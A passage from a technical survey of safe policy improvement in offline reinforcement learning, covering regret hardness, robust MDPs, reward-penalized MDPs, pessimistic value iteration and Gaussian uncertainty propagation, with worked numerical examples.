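Cycles make the inner problem harder still. Recall the attempt that fails with probability x, where one policy retries after a failure and the other gives up. Suppose the baseline is the one that retries, and x can be anything from 0 to 1. A new policy that gives up then falls short of the baseline by

x(1−x) / (4−x)

This loss is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 but positive everywhere in between, with a maximum of 7 − 4√3 (about 0.07) at x = 4 − 2√3 (about 0.54). An algorithm that checked only the two extreme models would therefore find no loss and wrongly declare the new policy safe.

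The square roots appear because the retrying policy can use the same uncertain pair many times, so its return is a ratio of two expressions in x. By combining many such cycles, Engelen and colleagues show that the inner problem is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots reaches a given integer. If no shared uncertain pair lies on a cycle, some extreme model is always the worst one, so a single extreme model is enough to prove that a policy falls short by more than a given amount, although finding it may take a long time.

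### The 2026 theorems on optimum-relative regret

Most of the theorems by Engelen and colleagues are about optimum-relative regret. Their "minimal robust regret" problem is to decide whether some policy keeps this regret below a threshold t in every model. They prove the problem is NP-hard and coNP-hard for (s,a)-rectangular sets, even if each uncertain action has only two possible next states. A problem is coNP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose "no" answers have proofs that are quick to check.

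| Question | (s,a)-rectangular sets | General polytopes |
|---|---|---|
| Does one given policy fall short of another by at most t in every model? | coNP-hard | ∀ℝ-complete |
| Is a given policy's optimum-relative regret at most t? | coNP-hard | ∀ℝ-complete |
| Does any policy have an optimum-relative regret of at most t? | NP-hard and coNP-hard | ∀ℝ-hard |

Only the first row applies directly to baseline regret. It describes the inner problem when the baseline is one of the two policies. A general polytope is a set defined by any linear constraints on the transition probabilities, including constraints that link different state-action pairs. The class ∀ℝ contains the problems that are no harder than deciding whether a polynomial inequality holds for all real values of its variables, including every problem in coNP.

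Linked constraints can force two transitions to have the same unknown probability p, so returns can be polynomials in p. A process that must make both transitions does so with probability p². With suitable payoffs, an action can have a return of p − p² before discounting. A policy that declines this action and receives 0 has a regret of up to 1/4, reached at p = 1/2. The policy can have positive regret exactly when the polynomial can be positive, and the construction works for any polynomial.

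To turn a comparison of two policies into regret against an optimal policy, Engelen and colleagues add a bonus action to every state. This action does what a chosen reference policy would do and gives a large extra reward, so always taking it is optimal in every model. Another policy's regret is then its shortfall against the reference policy plus a known constant.

To keep the new policy from collecting the bonus, the construction lets nature make any bonus action ruinous. A policy chosen before nature moves will avoid these actions, but the best policy for each model is chosen afterwards and can take them whenever nature has left them harmless. This construction does not work for baseline regret, because the baseline is also fixed in advance and copying it always gives zero regret.

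These are worst-case results, so they do not rule out algorithms that work well on many practical problems.

### When the baseline's transitions are known exactly

Petrik and colleagues identify one case in which the full problem is easy. Suppose the baseline is deterministic and e(x,π_B(x)) = 0 in every state, so there is no uncertainty about what the baseline's actions do. The baseline then has the same return b in every model, and the objective becomes

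max_π min_{ξ∈Ξ} ρ(π,ξ) − b

Subtracting a constant does not change which policy is best, so the max-min policy minimizes worst-case baseline regret. The algorithms for rectangular robust MDPs find this policy in polynomial time.

The policy is also safe without a test. Max-min failed earlier because the baseline's worst-case return could be far below its true return. Here the two are equal, so a policy whose worst-case return is at least as high as the baseline's also has at least as high a true return.

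Knowing only the baseline's return is not enough for this, as the two-state example showed.

### Ignoring errors in the baseline's transitions

Petrik and colleagues propose an approximate algorithm that treats every problem as if it were this easy case. It sets the error function to zero for the baseline's action in each state, leaves the other errors unchanged, and solves the resulting robust MDP.

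Each of the retailer's lapsed customers is worth 10 if won back. The baseline sends a reminder, which has won back 50% of them in 1,000 cases. Suppose a discount has won back 65% in another 1,000 cases, and each percentage could be off by about 11 points. The algorithm compares the discount's worst case, 5.4, with the reminder's estimate, 5, and switches to the discount. The exact regret objective allows for errors in both estimates. The reminder could then be worth as much as 6.1, which is more than the discount's worst case, so the exact solution keeps the reminder.

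Petrik and colleagues give two reasons for ignoring the baseline's errors. The baseline usually generated the data, so its transitions are the best estimated. And an error in a transition often affects both policies similarly, so it has little effect on the difference between them. This happens in the two-state example, where the algorithm correctly finds the optimal policy.

However, the safety proof requires the set to contain the true model, and the modified set may not. Suppose the baseline's action pays 10 with probability 0.1, so it is worth 1 on average, and an alternative always pays 0.5. If none of the recorded cases includes a payout, the baseline's action looks worth 0. The algorithm treats this estimate as exact and switches to the alternative, which supposedly guarantees an improvement of 0.5 but actually loses the company 0.5 on average.

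The chance of this mistake is 59% with five samples of the baseline's action, 12% with 20, and about 2% with 100. The exact objective would keep the baseline whenever Ξ contains the true model, because nature could then choose the true payout probability, at which switching is a loss.

The reviewers noted that the algorithm came with no guarantee, and one asked whether its error could be bounded. A bound follows from the tools already introduced. Let π̃ be the algorithm's policy, and consider a hybrid model with the estimated transitions for the baseline's actions and the true ones for all other actions. If Ξ contains the true model, the modified set contains this hybrid, so π̃ does at least as well as the baseline there. Moving from the hybrid to the true model changes only the transitions of the baseline's actions. Applying the earlier bound on the effect of model errors to each policy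 gives

ρ(π_B,P*) − ρ(π̃,P*) ≤ γR_max/(1−γ)² · Σ_x [ u_π̃(x) + u_πB(x) ] e(x,π_B(x))

The possible loss therefore shrinks to zero as data on the baseline's actions accumulate, no matter how poor the data on other actions are. But at realistic sample sizes, the bound is as loose as the earlier ones.

The algorithm's value is still a useful upper bound on the improvement that the exact objective could guarantee, because the modified set is a subset of the original and the worst case over it cannot be more severe. The 2016 acceptance test gives a lower bound, which is the max-min policy's worst case minus the baseline's best case, or zero if this is negative. Both bounds can be computed in polynomial time. In the two-state example, the lower bound is 0, and the upper bound and the exact answer are both 1.

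Laroche and colleagues left the algorithm out of their experiments for three reasons. They considered the assumption about the baseline too restrictive. If a baseline takes every action with some probability, setting the error to zero for all its actions removes all uncertainty, so the algorithm just solves the estimated model. They also found the algorithm too slow to run often enough to measure its safety, except on simple tasks. The faster solvers described earlier weaken this objection. They also wrote that the algorithm would need a conservative safety test to keep its guarantees, and that this test always failed in their experiments.

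The two justifications also only partly fit the original experiments. In the grid problem, Petrik and colleagues collected the data with a policy that chose actions uniformly at random, so the baseline's actions had no more data than the others. In the energy problem, a company trades electricity with a battery, and its actions do not affect prices. The algorithm nevertheless treats price movements as known when the company takes the baseline's action and uncertain when it takes any other. This favours the baseline without a statistical reason, since every recorded price change is equally informative about all the actions.

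### Moving the regret into a constraint

Laroche and colleagues respond to the hardness by changing the question. They start from a criterion that Delage and Mannor proposed in 2010, which maximizes the average return over all models, weighted by their probability given the data. The new policy must also be within ζ of the baseline with probability at least 1−δ. Laroche and colleagues replace the average with the return in the estimated model, and the probability with a requirement on every model in the uncertainty set:

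max_π ρ(π,P̂) subject to ρ(π,ξ) ≥ ρ(π_B,ξ) − ζ for every ξ ∈ Ξ

Baseline regret now only determines which policies are acceptable. Suppose policy A improves on the baseline by 1 in every model, while policy B improves on it by 5 in the estimated model and by 0 in the worst one. Minimizing worst-case regret selects A, but the constrained problem selects B, even with ζ = 0. Chow and colleagues also maximized the estimated return subject to a floor, but their constraint compared the new policy's worst case with a fixed number. The constraint here compares the new policy with the baseline in the same model, so shared uncertainty can cancel.

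The constraint leaves the computational difficulty in place, because checking whether a policy satisfies it still requires solving the hard inner problem of finding the model with the largest baseline regret.

Baseline bootstrapping avoids this check by searching only among policies that copy the baseline at poorly sampled pairs. A general bound then covers every policy in this smaller group, so nobody has to look for the worst model. The remaining task is to find the best of these policies for the estimated model, which ordinary policy iteration can do. The permitted shortfall in the resulting guarantee is

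ζ = (an error term that depends on N∧) − (the estimated improvement over the baseline)

If the estimated improvement were larger than the error term, ζ would be negative and the method would guarantee a real improvement. At practical thresholds, the error term is far too large for this.

Laroche and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not solve the constrained problem optimally. With a threshold of 20 samples, it cannot take an action with 19 samples more often than the baseline does, even if that action's worst case is better than the baseline's best case. The approximate algorithm of Petrik and colleagues could adopt that action, but it gives up the safety guarantee.

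### Dynamic programming for optimum-relative regret

Rigter and colleagues approximate the other kind of regret, using costs instead of rewards and a finite list of sampled models. For each sampled model q, the algorithm first computes the optimal expected cost from every state. The gap, gap_q(x,a), is the extra expected cost of taking action a once in state x and acting optimally afterwards, compared with acting optimally from the start. A policy's regret in a model is the expected sum of the gaps along its path.

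The algorithm then repeats the following update until the values converge:

reg(x) = min_a max_q [ gap_q(x,a) + Σ_x′ P_q(x′|x,a) reg(x′) ]

This resembles a robust Bellman update, with gaps in place of costs. Rigter and colleagues present the result as exact for (s,a)-rectangular sets and state that deterministic policies are sufficient in this case.

A small example contradicts both statements. A traveller can take a train that costs 1 or a road with an unknown toll of 0 or 2. The toll is the only uncertain quantity, so the uncertainty set is rectangular.

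| | Toll is 0 | Toll is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Regret of the train | 1 | 0 |
| Regret of the road | 0 | 1 |

Choosing between the train and the road by coin toss keeps the expected regret to at most 1/2, whatever the toll. The algorithm reports 1 because it evaluates the train's gap with a toll of 0 and the road's gap with a toll of 2, even though the toll can't be both.

Rigter and colleagues overlook this in their proof of exactness. They argue that in a rectangular set, any combination of transitions and costs from different samples is itself a possible model, so nature gains nothing by changing the sample at each step. This is correct for the transitions and costs, but the gaps also depend on the optimal costs. The combined model has its own optimal costs, which may differ from those in the samples that produced the gaps. The hardness theorem of Engelen and colleagues also suggests that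 the method is not exact, since an efficient exact method for all rectangular sets would efficiently solve an NP-hard problem.

The algorithm is still useful as an approximation. Nature could choose the same sample at every step, so the reported value is never lower than the policy's true worst-case regret over the sampled models.

To tighten this limit, Rigter and colleagues let nature change the sample only every n steps. The planner then chooses a plan for those n steps instead of a single action. Multiplying n by a whole number never raises the reported regret. In the toll example, n = 2 covers the whole journey, so a randomized plan can reach the correct value of 1/2. However, each update requires solving an optimization problem, and the time this takes can grow exponentially with the number of states reachable in n steps.

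The experiments covered medical treatment, disaster rescue and the navigation of an underwater glider. The method generally had lower worst-case regret than the alternatives and improved as n grew. An exact search over deterministic policies also did well, but could not solve the medical problems within ten minutes. All three problems had linked uncertainties, so the experiments did not test the claim that the method is exact for rectangular sets.

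The same recursion works with the baseline in place of the optimal policy. The gap becomes the gain from taking an action once and following the baseline afterwards. The update maximizes over actions and minimizes over samples. The baseline's own action has zero gain in every model, so keeping the baseline everywhere guarantees an improvement of zero. The computed policy guarantees at least as much, so it is safe in every sampled model. Like the original algorithm, this version may combine gains from models that cannot all be true, so it can miss improvements that the exact objective would find.

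## Penalizing rewards for state-action pairs with little data

The simplest method that Chow and colleagues propose needs neither a robust solver nor a search for the worst model. It keeps the estimated model and lowers each reward in proportion to the error function:

r̃(x,a) = r(x,a) − γR_max/(1−γ) · e(x,a)

The result is the reward-adjusted MDP (RaMDP). An action with few samples now has a lower reward, so the best policy for the RaMDP takes it only if its estimated advantage outweighs the penalty.

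### Why the adjusted return is a lower bound

Fix a policy π. Let v̂ be its value function in the estimated model and v_ξ its value function in some model ξ from the uncertainty set, both with the original rewards. Averaging the transitions over π's actions and subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives

v̂(x) − v_ξ(x) = γ Σ_x′ P̂(x′|x) [ v̂(x′) − v_ξ(x′) ] + γ Σ_x′ [ P̂(x′|x) − ξ(x′|x) ] v_ξ(x′)

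The first sum carries over the difference from the next states. The second is the new error that arises in x. By the argument in the first section, it is at most γR_max/(1−γ) · e_π(x), which is the penalty in x. So v̂ exceeds v_ξ by at most the discounted sum of penalties that π collects in the estimated model. Subtracting that sum from v̂ gives exactly π's value in the RaMDP. Writing ρ̃(π) for π's return there, we have ρ̃(π) ≤ ρ(π,ξ) for every ξ in Ξ, and therefore

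ρ̃(π) ≤ min_ξ ρ(π,ξ) ≤ ρ(π,P*)

The second inequality holds when Ξ contains the true model. In that case, the RaMDP's return is a lower bound on the true return, but it is never a tighter bound than the robust MDP's return.

Petrik and colleagues prove the comparison with the robust MDP this way. For the comparison with the true model, both papers use a different argument, which assumes that the RaMDP's own values are at most R_max/(1−γ) in absolute value. This assumption can fail. With γ = 0.95 and R_max = 1, a state-action pair without data has e = 2 and a penalty of 38, so values can fall as low as −780, well below the limit of −20. The lower bound still holds because the derivation above does not need this assumption.

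### The acceptance test

The company computes the best policy for the RaMDP and adopts it if its adjusted return exceeds the threshold used in the robust tests. That threshold is the baseline's known return in the 2015 version and the baseline's best-case return over Ξ in the 2016 version. An accepted policy is safe because its true return is at least its adjusted return.

If this test accepts a policy, the corresponding robust test also accepts one, since the max-min policy's floor is at least as high as any other policy's. The converse does not hold, so the RaMDP test can reject its policy when the robust test accepts one.

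Any method for ordinary MDPs can solve the penalized problem, because only the rewards have changed. Chow and colleagues give the computational complexity of value iteration as on the order of |A||X|²/(1−γ), compared with |A||X|³ log|X|/(1−γ) for the robust version. The sorting method described earlier has since removed most of this difference for L1 sets, so the remaining advantage is mainly convenience. The 2016 test still requires computing the baseline's best case, which is a robust problem. But by the same derivation, adding the penalties instead of subtracting them gives an upper bound on that best case. With this bound, an ordinary solver can do all the computation, though the test becomes stricter.

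The two papers also limit how far the result can fall below the optimum, with the same bounds as for the robust tests, but the gap in the proof affects these limits. Suppose that in a company's simulator, the best action has a 1% chance each month of leading to a state without data, although this never happens in reality. The action earns 1 a month, has e = 0.02 and otherwise leaves the state unchanged. The baseline's action earns 0, has e = 0 and always leaves the state unchanged. The published bound limits the loss to 15.2. But if the state without data gives a reward of 0 and can't be left in the simulator, its adjusted value is −760. The RaMDP therefore avoids the best action, and the company loses the full 20. A correct bound uses the optimal policy's occupancy distribution in the estimated model instead of the one in the true MDP.

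### What the guarantee costs

For γ = 0.95 and R_max = 1, the penalty is 19·e(x,a). The table shows this penalty for the retailer's 25 states and 4 actions, with δ = 0.05 and the same number of samples for every state-action pair.

| Samples per pair | Error e | Penalty per month | Total deducted from the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.71 | 13.4 | 268 |
| 1,000 | 0.22 | 4.2 | 85 |
| 18,000 | 0.053 | 1.0 | 20 |
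| 1,800,000 | 0.0053 | 0.1 | 2 |

No reward exceeds 1 and no return exceeds 20. With 1,000 samples per pair, even a policy that earned the maximum every month would have an adjusted return of about −65, which is lower than any return the retailer could get. The test cannot accept a new policy until each pair has about 4,500 samples, and even then only if the new policy returns 20 and the baseline returns −20.

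Chow and colleagues trace the problem to the penalty's assumption that a state with the highest possible value can be reached from every other state. The penalty is calculated as if nature moved all the probability it can shift, e/2, from a state with value 20 to one with value −20, reducing the expected value by 40 per unit of probability moved.

The customer in the earlier example yields 1 in each active month and is active half the time, regardless of what happened before. An active customer is worth only 1 more than an inactive one, so the same shift lowers the return by one-fortieth as much. With 1,000 samples, the robust MDP lowers the estimated return from 9.5 to 7.4, while the RaMDP lowers it to −75.

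The total deduction determines whether a policy passes the test, but only differences between penalties affect which policy looks best. Every pair in the table has the same penalty, so if the process never ends, every policy loses the same amount, and the RaMDP's best policy is π_sim, the policy that solves the estimated model. A useful penalty could therefore be far smaller than the guarantee requires, as long as it is still larger for poorly sampled actions than for well-sampled ones.

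### A smaller penalty, chosen by tuning

Laroche and colleagues keep the dependence on the sample size but let the user choose the coefficient:

r̃(x,a) = r̂(x,a) − κ / √N(x,a)

Here r̂ is the average observed reward. Allowing for errors in it raises the theoretical coefficient of e slightly, to R_max/(1−γ). For their five-by-five grid with δ = 0.1, they state that the theory requires a κ of 100, although their formula gives about 141. They tried 21 values of κ from 0.0001 to 100, and 0.003 worked best. Part of this gap is avoidable, because no return on the grid exceeds 1, and using 1 instead of 20 as the largest value would lower the theoretical κ to about 14.

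The penalty worked only in a narrow range of κ, between 0.002 and 0.004. At 0.004 and above, the policy avoided the goal, as the robust policies did, and at 0.002 and below it behaved much like π_sim. These values are hard to reconcile with the printed formula. For pairs with at least one sample, κ = 0.004 deducts at most 0.004/0.05 = 0.08 from the return, while the best policy on the grid returns 0.6. A deduction that small should not keep a policy away from the goal, so the experiments probably scaled the penalty differently.

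The right κ also depends on the problem. In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, a search over settings selected 0.05 for randomly generated MDPs and 2 for Wet Chicken, a problem in which a boat earns more the closer it drifts to a waterfall. Returns in Wet Chicken lie between 0 and 80, and a κ that came with a guarantee would be about 270. Both studies chose κ by running the resulting policies in the true environment, over thousands of data sets. A company with only its logs cannot do this, so it would have to guess κ or tune it in a simulator that may be wrong.

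The example of lapsed customers from the first section illustrates the effect of κ. Reminders are worth 5, based on 1,000 recorded cases, while calls appear to be worth 10 because of a single lucky call. The adjusted values are 5 − κ/31.6 for reminders and 10 − κ for calls, so the retailer avoids mistakenly switching to calls only if κ is above about 5.2. At κ = 10, a discount with an estimated value of 6.5 replaces the reminder if it has 100 recorded cases, but not if it has 25.

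Once κ is reduced, the adjusted value is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the true value. At κ = 1, the telephone call has an adjusted value of 9 but a true value of 2, so an acceptance test based on adjusted returns could approve a harmful policy.

Without the acceptance test, the method no longer compares the new policy with the baseline, which would matter even if every penalty were large enough. Suppose the baseline's action is worth 5 but has only 16 recorded cases, while an alternative is worth 3 and has 1,600. At κ = 10, their adjusted values are 2.5 and 2.75, so the retailer switches to the worse action. This can happen because the penalized objective doesn't include the baseline and favors actions whose values are well known. It is less likely when the baseline generated the logs.

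Users of the κ variant usually accept both losses. Laroche and colleagues report results without the test because it never passed, and *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* does not list RaMDP among the provably safe methods.

### Giving rare pairs the lowest possible value

The same paper tests a more drastic rule, R-MIN. It inverts R-MAX, an exploration method by Brafman and Tennenholtz that gives rarely tried pairs the highest possible value so that the learner will try them. In R-MIN, every pair with at most N∧ samples gets the value R_min/(1−γ), where R_min is the lowest possible reward. Other pairs get the ordinary Bellman update. The algorithm applies the rule in every round of updates, so an action also loses value if it is likely to lead to a state where every action is rarely tried.

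If the retailer's rewards can be as low as −1, the lowest possible value is −20. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of leading to a state whose true value is 10 but where no action has more than N∧ samples. R-MIN understates the action's value by 0.95·0.1·30 = 2.85. The policy may then steer customers away from a state that the baseline passes through without trouble. Baseline bootstrapping would copy the baseline in that state.

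In the paper's experiments, the best N∧ was 3 on both benchmarks. At that threshold, R-MIN treats a pair with four samples as fully known, so it removes the single lucky call but not four lucky calls. R-MIN doesn't penalize errors in the remaining pairs, so it provides no lower bound on the true return.

### Pessimistic value iteration

A separate line of theory has arrived at smaller penalties that still give a guarantee. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) starts from exploration methods that add a bonus to rarely tried actions and flips its sign. Pessimistic value iteration repeats the update

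Q̂(x,a) = r(x,a) + γ Σ_x′ P̂(x′|x,a) v̂(x′) − b(x,a), with v̂(x) = max_a Q̂(x,a)

until the values converge, and then takes the action with the highest Q̂ in each state. With b equal to the RaMDP's penalty, this is value iteration on the RaMDP. But b only has to cover the error in a single number, the average of v̂ over the next states. It need not cover every possible error in the transition distribution.

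*Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (2025) contains a short proof that this is enough. The proof starts from Q̂ and applies the Bellman update of the computed policy with the true transitions. Because b covers the estimation error, the result is at least Q̂ in every entry. Raising a value never lowers the result of the next update, so repeating the update never decreases the values. The updates converge to the policy's true action values, which are therefore at least Q̂.

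That paper also keeps the penalized average at or above the lowest value among the next states, since no transition distribution could give a lower average. If the RaMDP had this floor, the lower bound for the half-active customer would rise from −75 to 0. The floor would also keep all values within their possible range, which would repair the published bound on the RaMDP's loss.

The simplest choice of b comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the values. *Exact Fast Batch Simulation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version by Yin and Wang for processes with H steps. Its penalty is cHι/√N for a pair with N samples and cHι for a pair with none, where c is a constant and ι = log(H|X||A|/δ). The number of states appears only as |X| inside the logarithm, whereas the RaMDP's error function contains 2^|X|.

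A Bernstein penalty also uses the variance of v̂ over the next states. One computable form, due to Maurer and Pontil, is

b = γ [ √(2·Var·L/N) + 7·(range of values)·L / (3(N−1)) ]

where Var is the sample variance and L = log(2|X||A|/δ). If all the likely next states are worth about the same, the first term is small, and the second shrinks in proportion to 1/N instead of 1/√N.

For the half-active customer, Var is about 0.25. The table gives the total deducted from the estimated return of 9.5, with no floor applied. These figures assume that v̂ was fixed before the data arrived.

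| Method | 1,000 samples per pair | 100,000 samples per pair |
|---|---|---|
| RaMDP | 85 | 8.5 |
| Hoeffding penalty | 47 | 4.7 |
| Bernstein penalty | 16 | 0.3 |
| Robust MDP with the L1 set | 2.1 | 0.2 |

The Bernstein penalty approaches the robust MDP's precision as data accumulate. It uses an ordinary average and a variance instead of searching for the worst distribution.

v̂ actually comes from the same data as P̂, so a valid proof has to deal with the dependence between them. An earlier analysis split the data into about 1/(1−γ) parts, which is 20 in this case. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reuses all the data.

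Another difficulty is that a variance-based penalty changes with v̂. Raising the value of one next state could increase the variance so much that the penalized average falls, which would break the usual convergence argument. A minimum penalty proportional to 1/N prevents this. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) explains that wherever the variance term exceeds this minimum, each next-state value still has a nonnegative weight, and the weights sum to γ. The updates therefore converge as in an ordinary MDP.

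### When pessimism implies an improvement on the baseline

Let π̂ be the computed policy, and let u_π(x,a) be the discounted share of time in which policy π takes action a in state x. If b covers the errors in both directions, then for any policy π

ρ(π,P*) − ρ(π̂,P*) ≤ 2/(1−γ) · Σ_{x,a} u_π(x,a) b(x,a)

The true return of π̂ is at least its pessimistic estimate, which is at least the pessimistic estimate for π. That estimate understates π's true return by at most the penalty plus the estimation error at each step, hence the factor of two. State-action pairs that π never uses do not appear in the bound. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains, for the case where π is the optimal policy, that only underestimating π adds to the loss. Overestimating other policies does no harm as long as the penalties cover the errors.

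The coefficient C* measures how well the data cover the optimal policy. It is the largest ratio between how often the optimal policy uses a state-action pair and how often the data-collecting policy does. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) compares bounds for processes with H steps and n recorded runs. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, a Hoeffding-style method called VI-LCB falls short of the optimum by at most √(H⁵|X|C*/n), and a variance-based method by at most √(H³|X|C*/n). No method can improve on the second rate in general. To guarantee the same accuracy, the first bound requires H² times as much data as the second, or 400 times as much for 20 steps. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the corresponding result for discounted problems, where VI-LCB with a Bernstein penalty needs the smallest possible order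 of samples.

These theorems compare the new policy with the optimum, but the inequality above holds for any π, including the baseline. If the baseline generated the logs, they cover it as well as any data set of that size can. The new policy's possible shortfall against the baseline then shrinks to zero as the logs grow, but it remains large at realistic sizes. Suppose a deterministic baseline uses 25 state-action pairs, each sampled 4,000 times, and customers are active half the time, as before. The bound on the shortfall is then about 49 with Hoeffding penalties and 9 with Bernstein penalties.

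The theorem guarantees an improvement only if some other policy beats the baseline by more than the right-hand side of the inequality for that policy. This requires data on actions that the baseline seldom takes. If the baseline takes a better action 10% of the time, a policy that always takes it has a coverage ratio of 10, provided the change doesn't affect which states customers visit. If the baseline never takes the action, the ratio is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. *Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that C* is close to 1 when the data-collecting policy is nearly optimal. The method then needs the least data, but that policy also has little room for improvement.

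A company that knows its baseline's return does not need these bounds. The pessimistic estimate for π̂ is a lower bound on the true return, so the company can use it in the RaMDP's acceptance test. With Bernstein penalties, this test accepts far more policies than the original test.

The newest results apply the same idea to other objectives. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) runs value iteration on an estimated model with penalized rewards for a decision-maker who is sensitive to risk as well as to the average return. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, from November 2026, brings the baseline back into the objective. It charges a policy for departing from a reference policy π_ref, at a rate β per unit of Kullback-Leibler divergence, and computes

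π̂(a|x) ∝ π_ref(a|x) · exp( Q̂(x,a)/β )

Suppose the reference policy is the baseline, which sends reminders 99% of the time and telephones 1% of the time. If the call's penalized value is higher than the reminder's by 1 and β = 1, the new policy telephones 2.7% of the time. If the lucky call were not penalized and its value were higher by 5, the new policy would telephone 60% of the time, so the penalty is still needed even when the policy is kept close to the baseline.

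For this objective, the paper's bound on the loss is quadratic in the estimation errors, so halving the errors cuts the bound to a quarter. The bound also limits how far the new policy's return can fall below the baseline's. The objective does not penalize copying the baseline, so the baseline's score equals its return, and the best achievable score is at least that high. The new policy's return is at least its own score, so if that score is within ζ of the best, the return is at most ζ below the baseline's.

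## Carrying model uncertainty through Bellman updates

The penalties above add up along a policy's path as if every estimate were wrong in the harmful direction. Independent errors partly cancel, so the total error in a return is usually much smaller than the sum of their sizes. Researchers at Siemens therefore computed a variance for each estimated action value and subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation σ from that value.

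### Gaussian error propagation

Suppose a shop estimates that it has 100 customers, with σ = 5, and earns 10 from each, with σ = 1. The estimated profit is 1,000. An error of 5 customers changes the profit by 50, and an error of 1 in the earnings per customer changes it by 100. If the two errors are independent, their squares add, and the profit has σ = √(50² + 100²) ≈ 112. In the worst case, the errors add up to 150.

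Gaussian error propagation applies this rule to any smooth function f of uncertain inputs x. The Jacobian matrix D holds the derivative of each output with respect to each input. The covariance matrix Cov(x) holds the variances of the inputs on its diagonal and their covariances elsewhere. To a first approximation,

Cov(f) = D Cov(x) Dᵀ

The formula is exact if f is linear. Otherwise it is accurate only when the errors are small.

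### The full-covariance method

In 2008, Schneegass, Udluft and Martinetz applied this formula to the Bellman update in *Uncertainty Propagation for Quality Assurance in Reinforcement Learning*. With Q for the action values and rewards that may depend on the next state, the update is

Q(x,a) ← Σ_x′ P̂(x′|x,a) [ R̂(x,a,x′) + γ v(x′) ]

Its inputs are the old action values, the estimated transition probabilities and the estimated rewards. The method puts all three in one long vector with covariance matrix C. Each time it updates Q, it also computes

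C ← D C Dᵀ

In D, the derivative of the new value is γπ(a′|x′)P̂(x′|x,a) with respect to the old value Q(x′,a′), R̂(x,a,x′) + γv(x′) with respect to the transition probability, and P̂(x′|x,a) with respect to the reward. The update leaves the estimates of P and R unchanged.

The matrix must include the covariances between Q and the estimates, because the same estimates enter every update. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a company repeats one action that earns an estimated 1 a month, with σ = 0.1. The estimated value is 10. If the monthly estimate is 0.1 too high, the same error recurs every month and makes the value 1 too high, so the value's σ is 1. Treating each month's error as independent would give a σ of only 0.23.

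Schneegass and colleagues prove that Q and C converge to a fixed point, apart from exceptional cases. Q converges as usual because it does not depend on C. The matrix D then converges too, and the repeated multiplications form a geometric series whose limit depends only on the initial covariances of P and R.

If the estimates for different state-action pairs are independent, the variance at this fixed point is

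σ²(i) = Σ_j n_ij² ℓ_j

Here n_ij is the expected discounted number of times the process uses pair j after starting with pair i, and ℓ_j is the variance that the estimates for pair j add to a single update. With known rewards and observed frequencies, ℓ_j equals γ² times the variance of v over the next states, divided by N − 1.

In the earlier example, the customer is active half the time, with γ = 0.95 and 1,000 samples per pair. An active customer is worth 1 more than an inactive one, so ℓ is about 0.00023. Starting from the inactive state, the discounted number of visits is 10.5 to that state and 9.5 to the active one. The estimated return of 9.5 therefore has a σ of about 0.21, and subtracting 2σ lowers it to 9.1. The robust MDP with the L1 set lowered it to 7.4, but its guarantee is stronger because it holds for every policy at once and does not assume a particular distribution of errors.

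With 25 states and 4 actions, the vector has 100 action values, 2,500 transition probabilities and up to 2,500 rewards, so the full matrix C has about 26 million entries.

### Why the uncertainty must enter policy improvement

Once the updates have converged, the method computes a lower limit for each action:

Q(x,a) − ξσ(x,a)

The user chooses ξ. If the true value is normally distributed around the estimate, it exceeds this limit with probability 84% for ξ = 1 and 97.7% for ξ = 2.

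Q and σ both describe taking an action once and following the original policy afterwards. They no longer apply if the company solves the estimated model as usual and then changes its action in every state to the one with the highest limit.

Suppose a company can sell a machine for an estimated 10, with σ = 1, or rent it out for an estimated 0.96 a month, with σ = 0.3, and face the same choice a month later. With γ = 0.9 and ξ = 1, the possibilities are:

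| Plan | Estimated value | σ | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell now | 10 | 1 | 9.00 |
| Rent for one month, then sell | 9.96 | 0.95 | 9.01 |
| Always rent | 9.6 | 3 | 6.6 |

The best policy for the estimated model is to sell. Renting looks slightly better when judged by the limits for a single month's change. But the company would face the same choice every month and so would always rent, and the limit for always renting is only 6.6.

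Schneegass and colleagues therefore choose the action with the highest Q − ξσ in every round of policy improvement, then update Q and σ for the new policy. In this example, the method never converges. Once the policy is to rent, the limit for renting falls to 6.6, so the method switches back to selling. Renting for a single month then looks better again.

Oscillation has a second cause. Suppose two offers each earn an estimated 1 a month, with independent errors of σ = 0.1. The offer in use has a value of 10 with σ = 1, because its error recurs every month. Using the other offer once and then returning has the same value, but a σ of only 0.91. The method therefore always switches to the offer not in use.

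Using each offer half the time solves this problem. The value is still 10, but σ falls to 0.71 because the errors of the two offers partly cancel. The best policy for a positive ξ may therefore be random, for the same reason that investors diversify.

To find such a policy, the algorithm starts with equal probabilities for all actions. In round m, it raises the probability of the action with the highest limit by 1/m, up to a maximum of 1, and scales down the others. The steps shrink, but their sum grows without bound, so the algorithm can reach any policy. Schneegass and colleagues infer from this that the method converges. But their fixed-point theorem covers only policy evaluation and ordinary policy iteration, and shrinking steps alone do not prove convergence, since a sequence with steps of 1/m can keep moving without settling.

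In a 2010 book chapter, *Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, Schneegass, Hans and Udluft show how the policy changes with ξ in a problem with two states and two actions. At ξ = 0 the policy is deterministic. At ξ = 2/3 it takes the better action in the first state 67% of the time and is still deterministic in the second. At ξ = 4 it takes each action about half the time in both states.

### DUIPI: keeping only the variances

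Hans and Udluft (2009), in *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation for Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data*, made the method much faster by dropping every covariance. Their version, DUIPI, stores one variance per action value and updates it by

σ²_Q(x,a) ← Σ_x′ [γP̂(x′|x,a)]² σ²_v(x′) + Σ_x′ [R̂(x,a,x′) + γv(x′)]² σ²_P(x′|x,a) + Σ_x′ P̂(x′|x,a)² σ²_R(x,a,x′)

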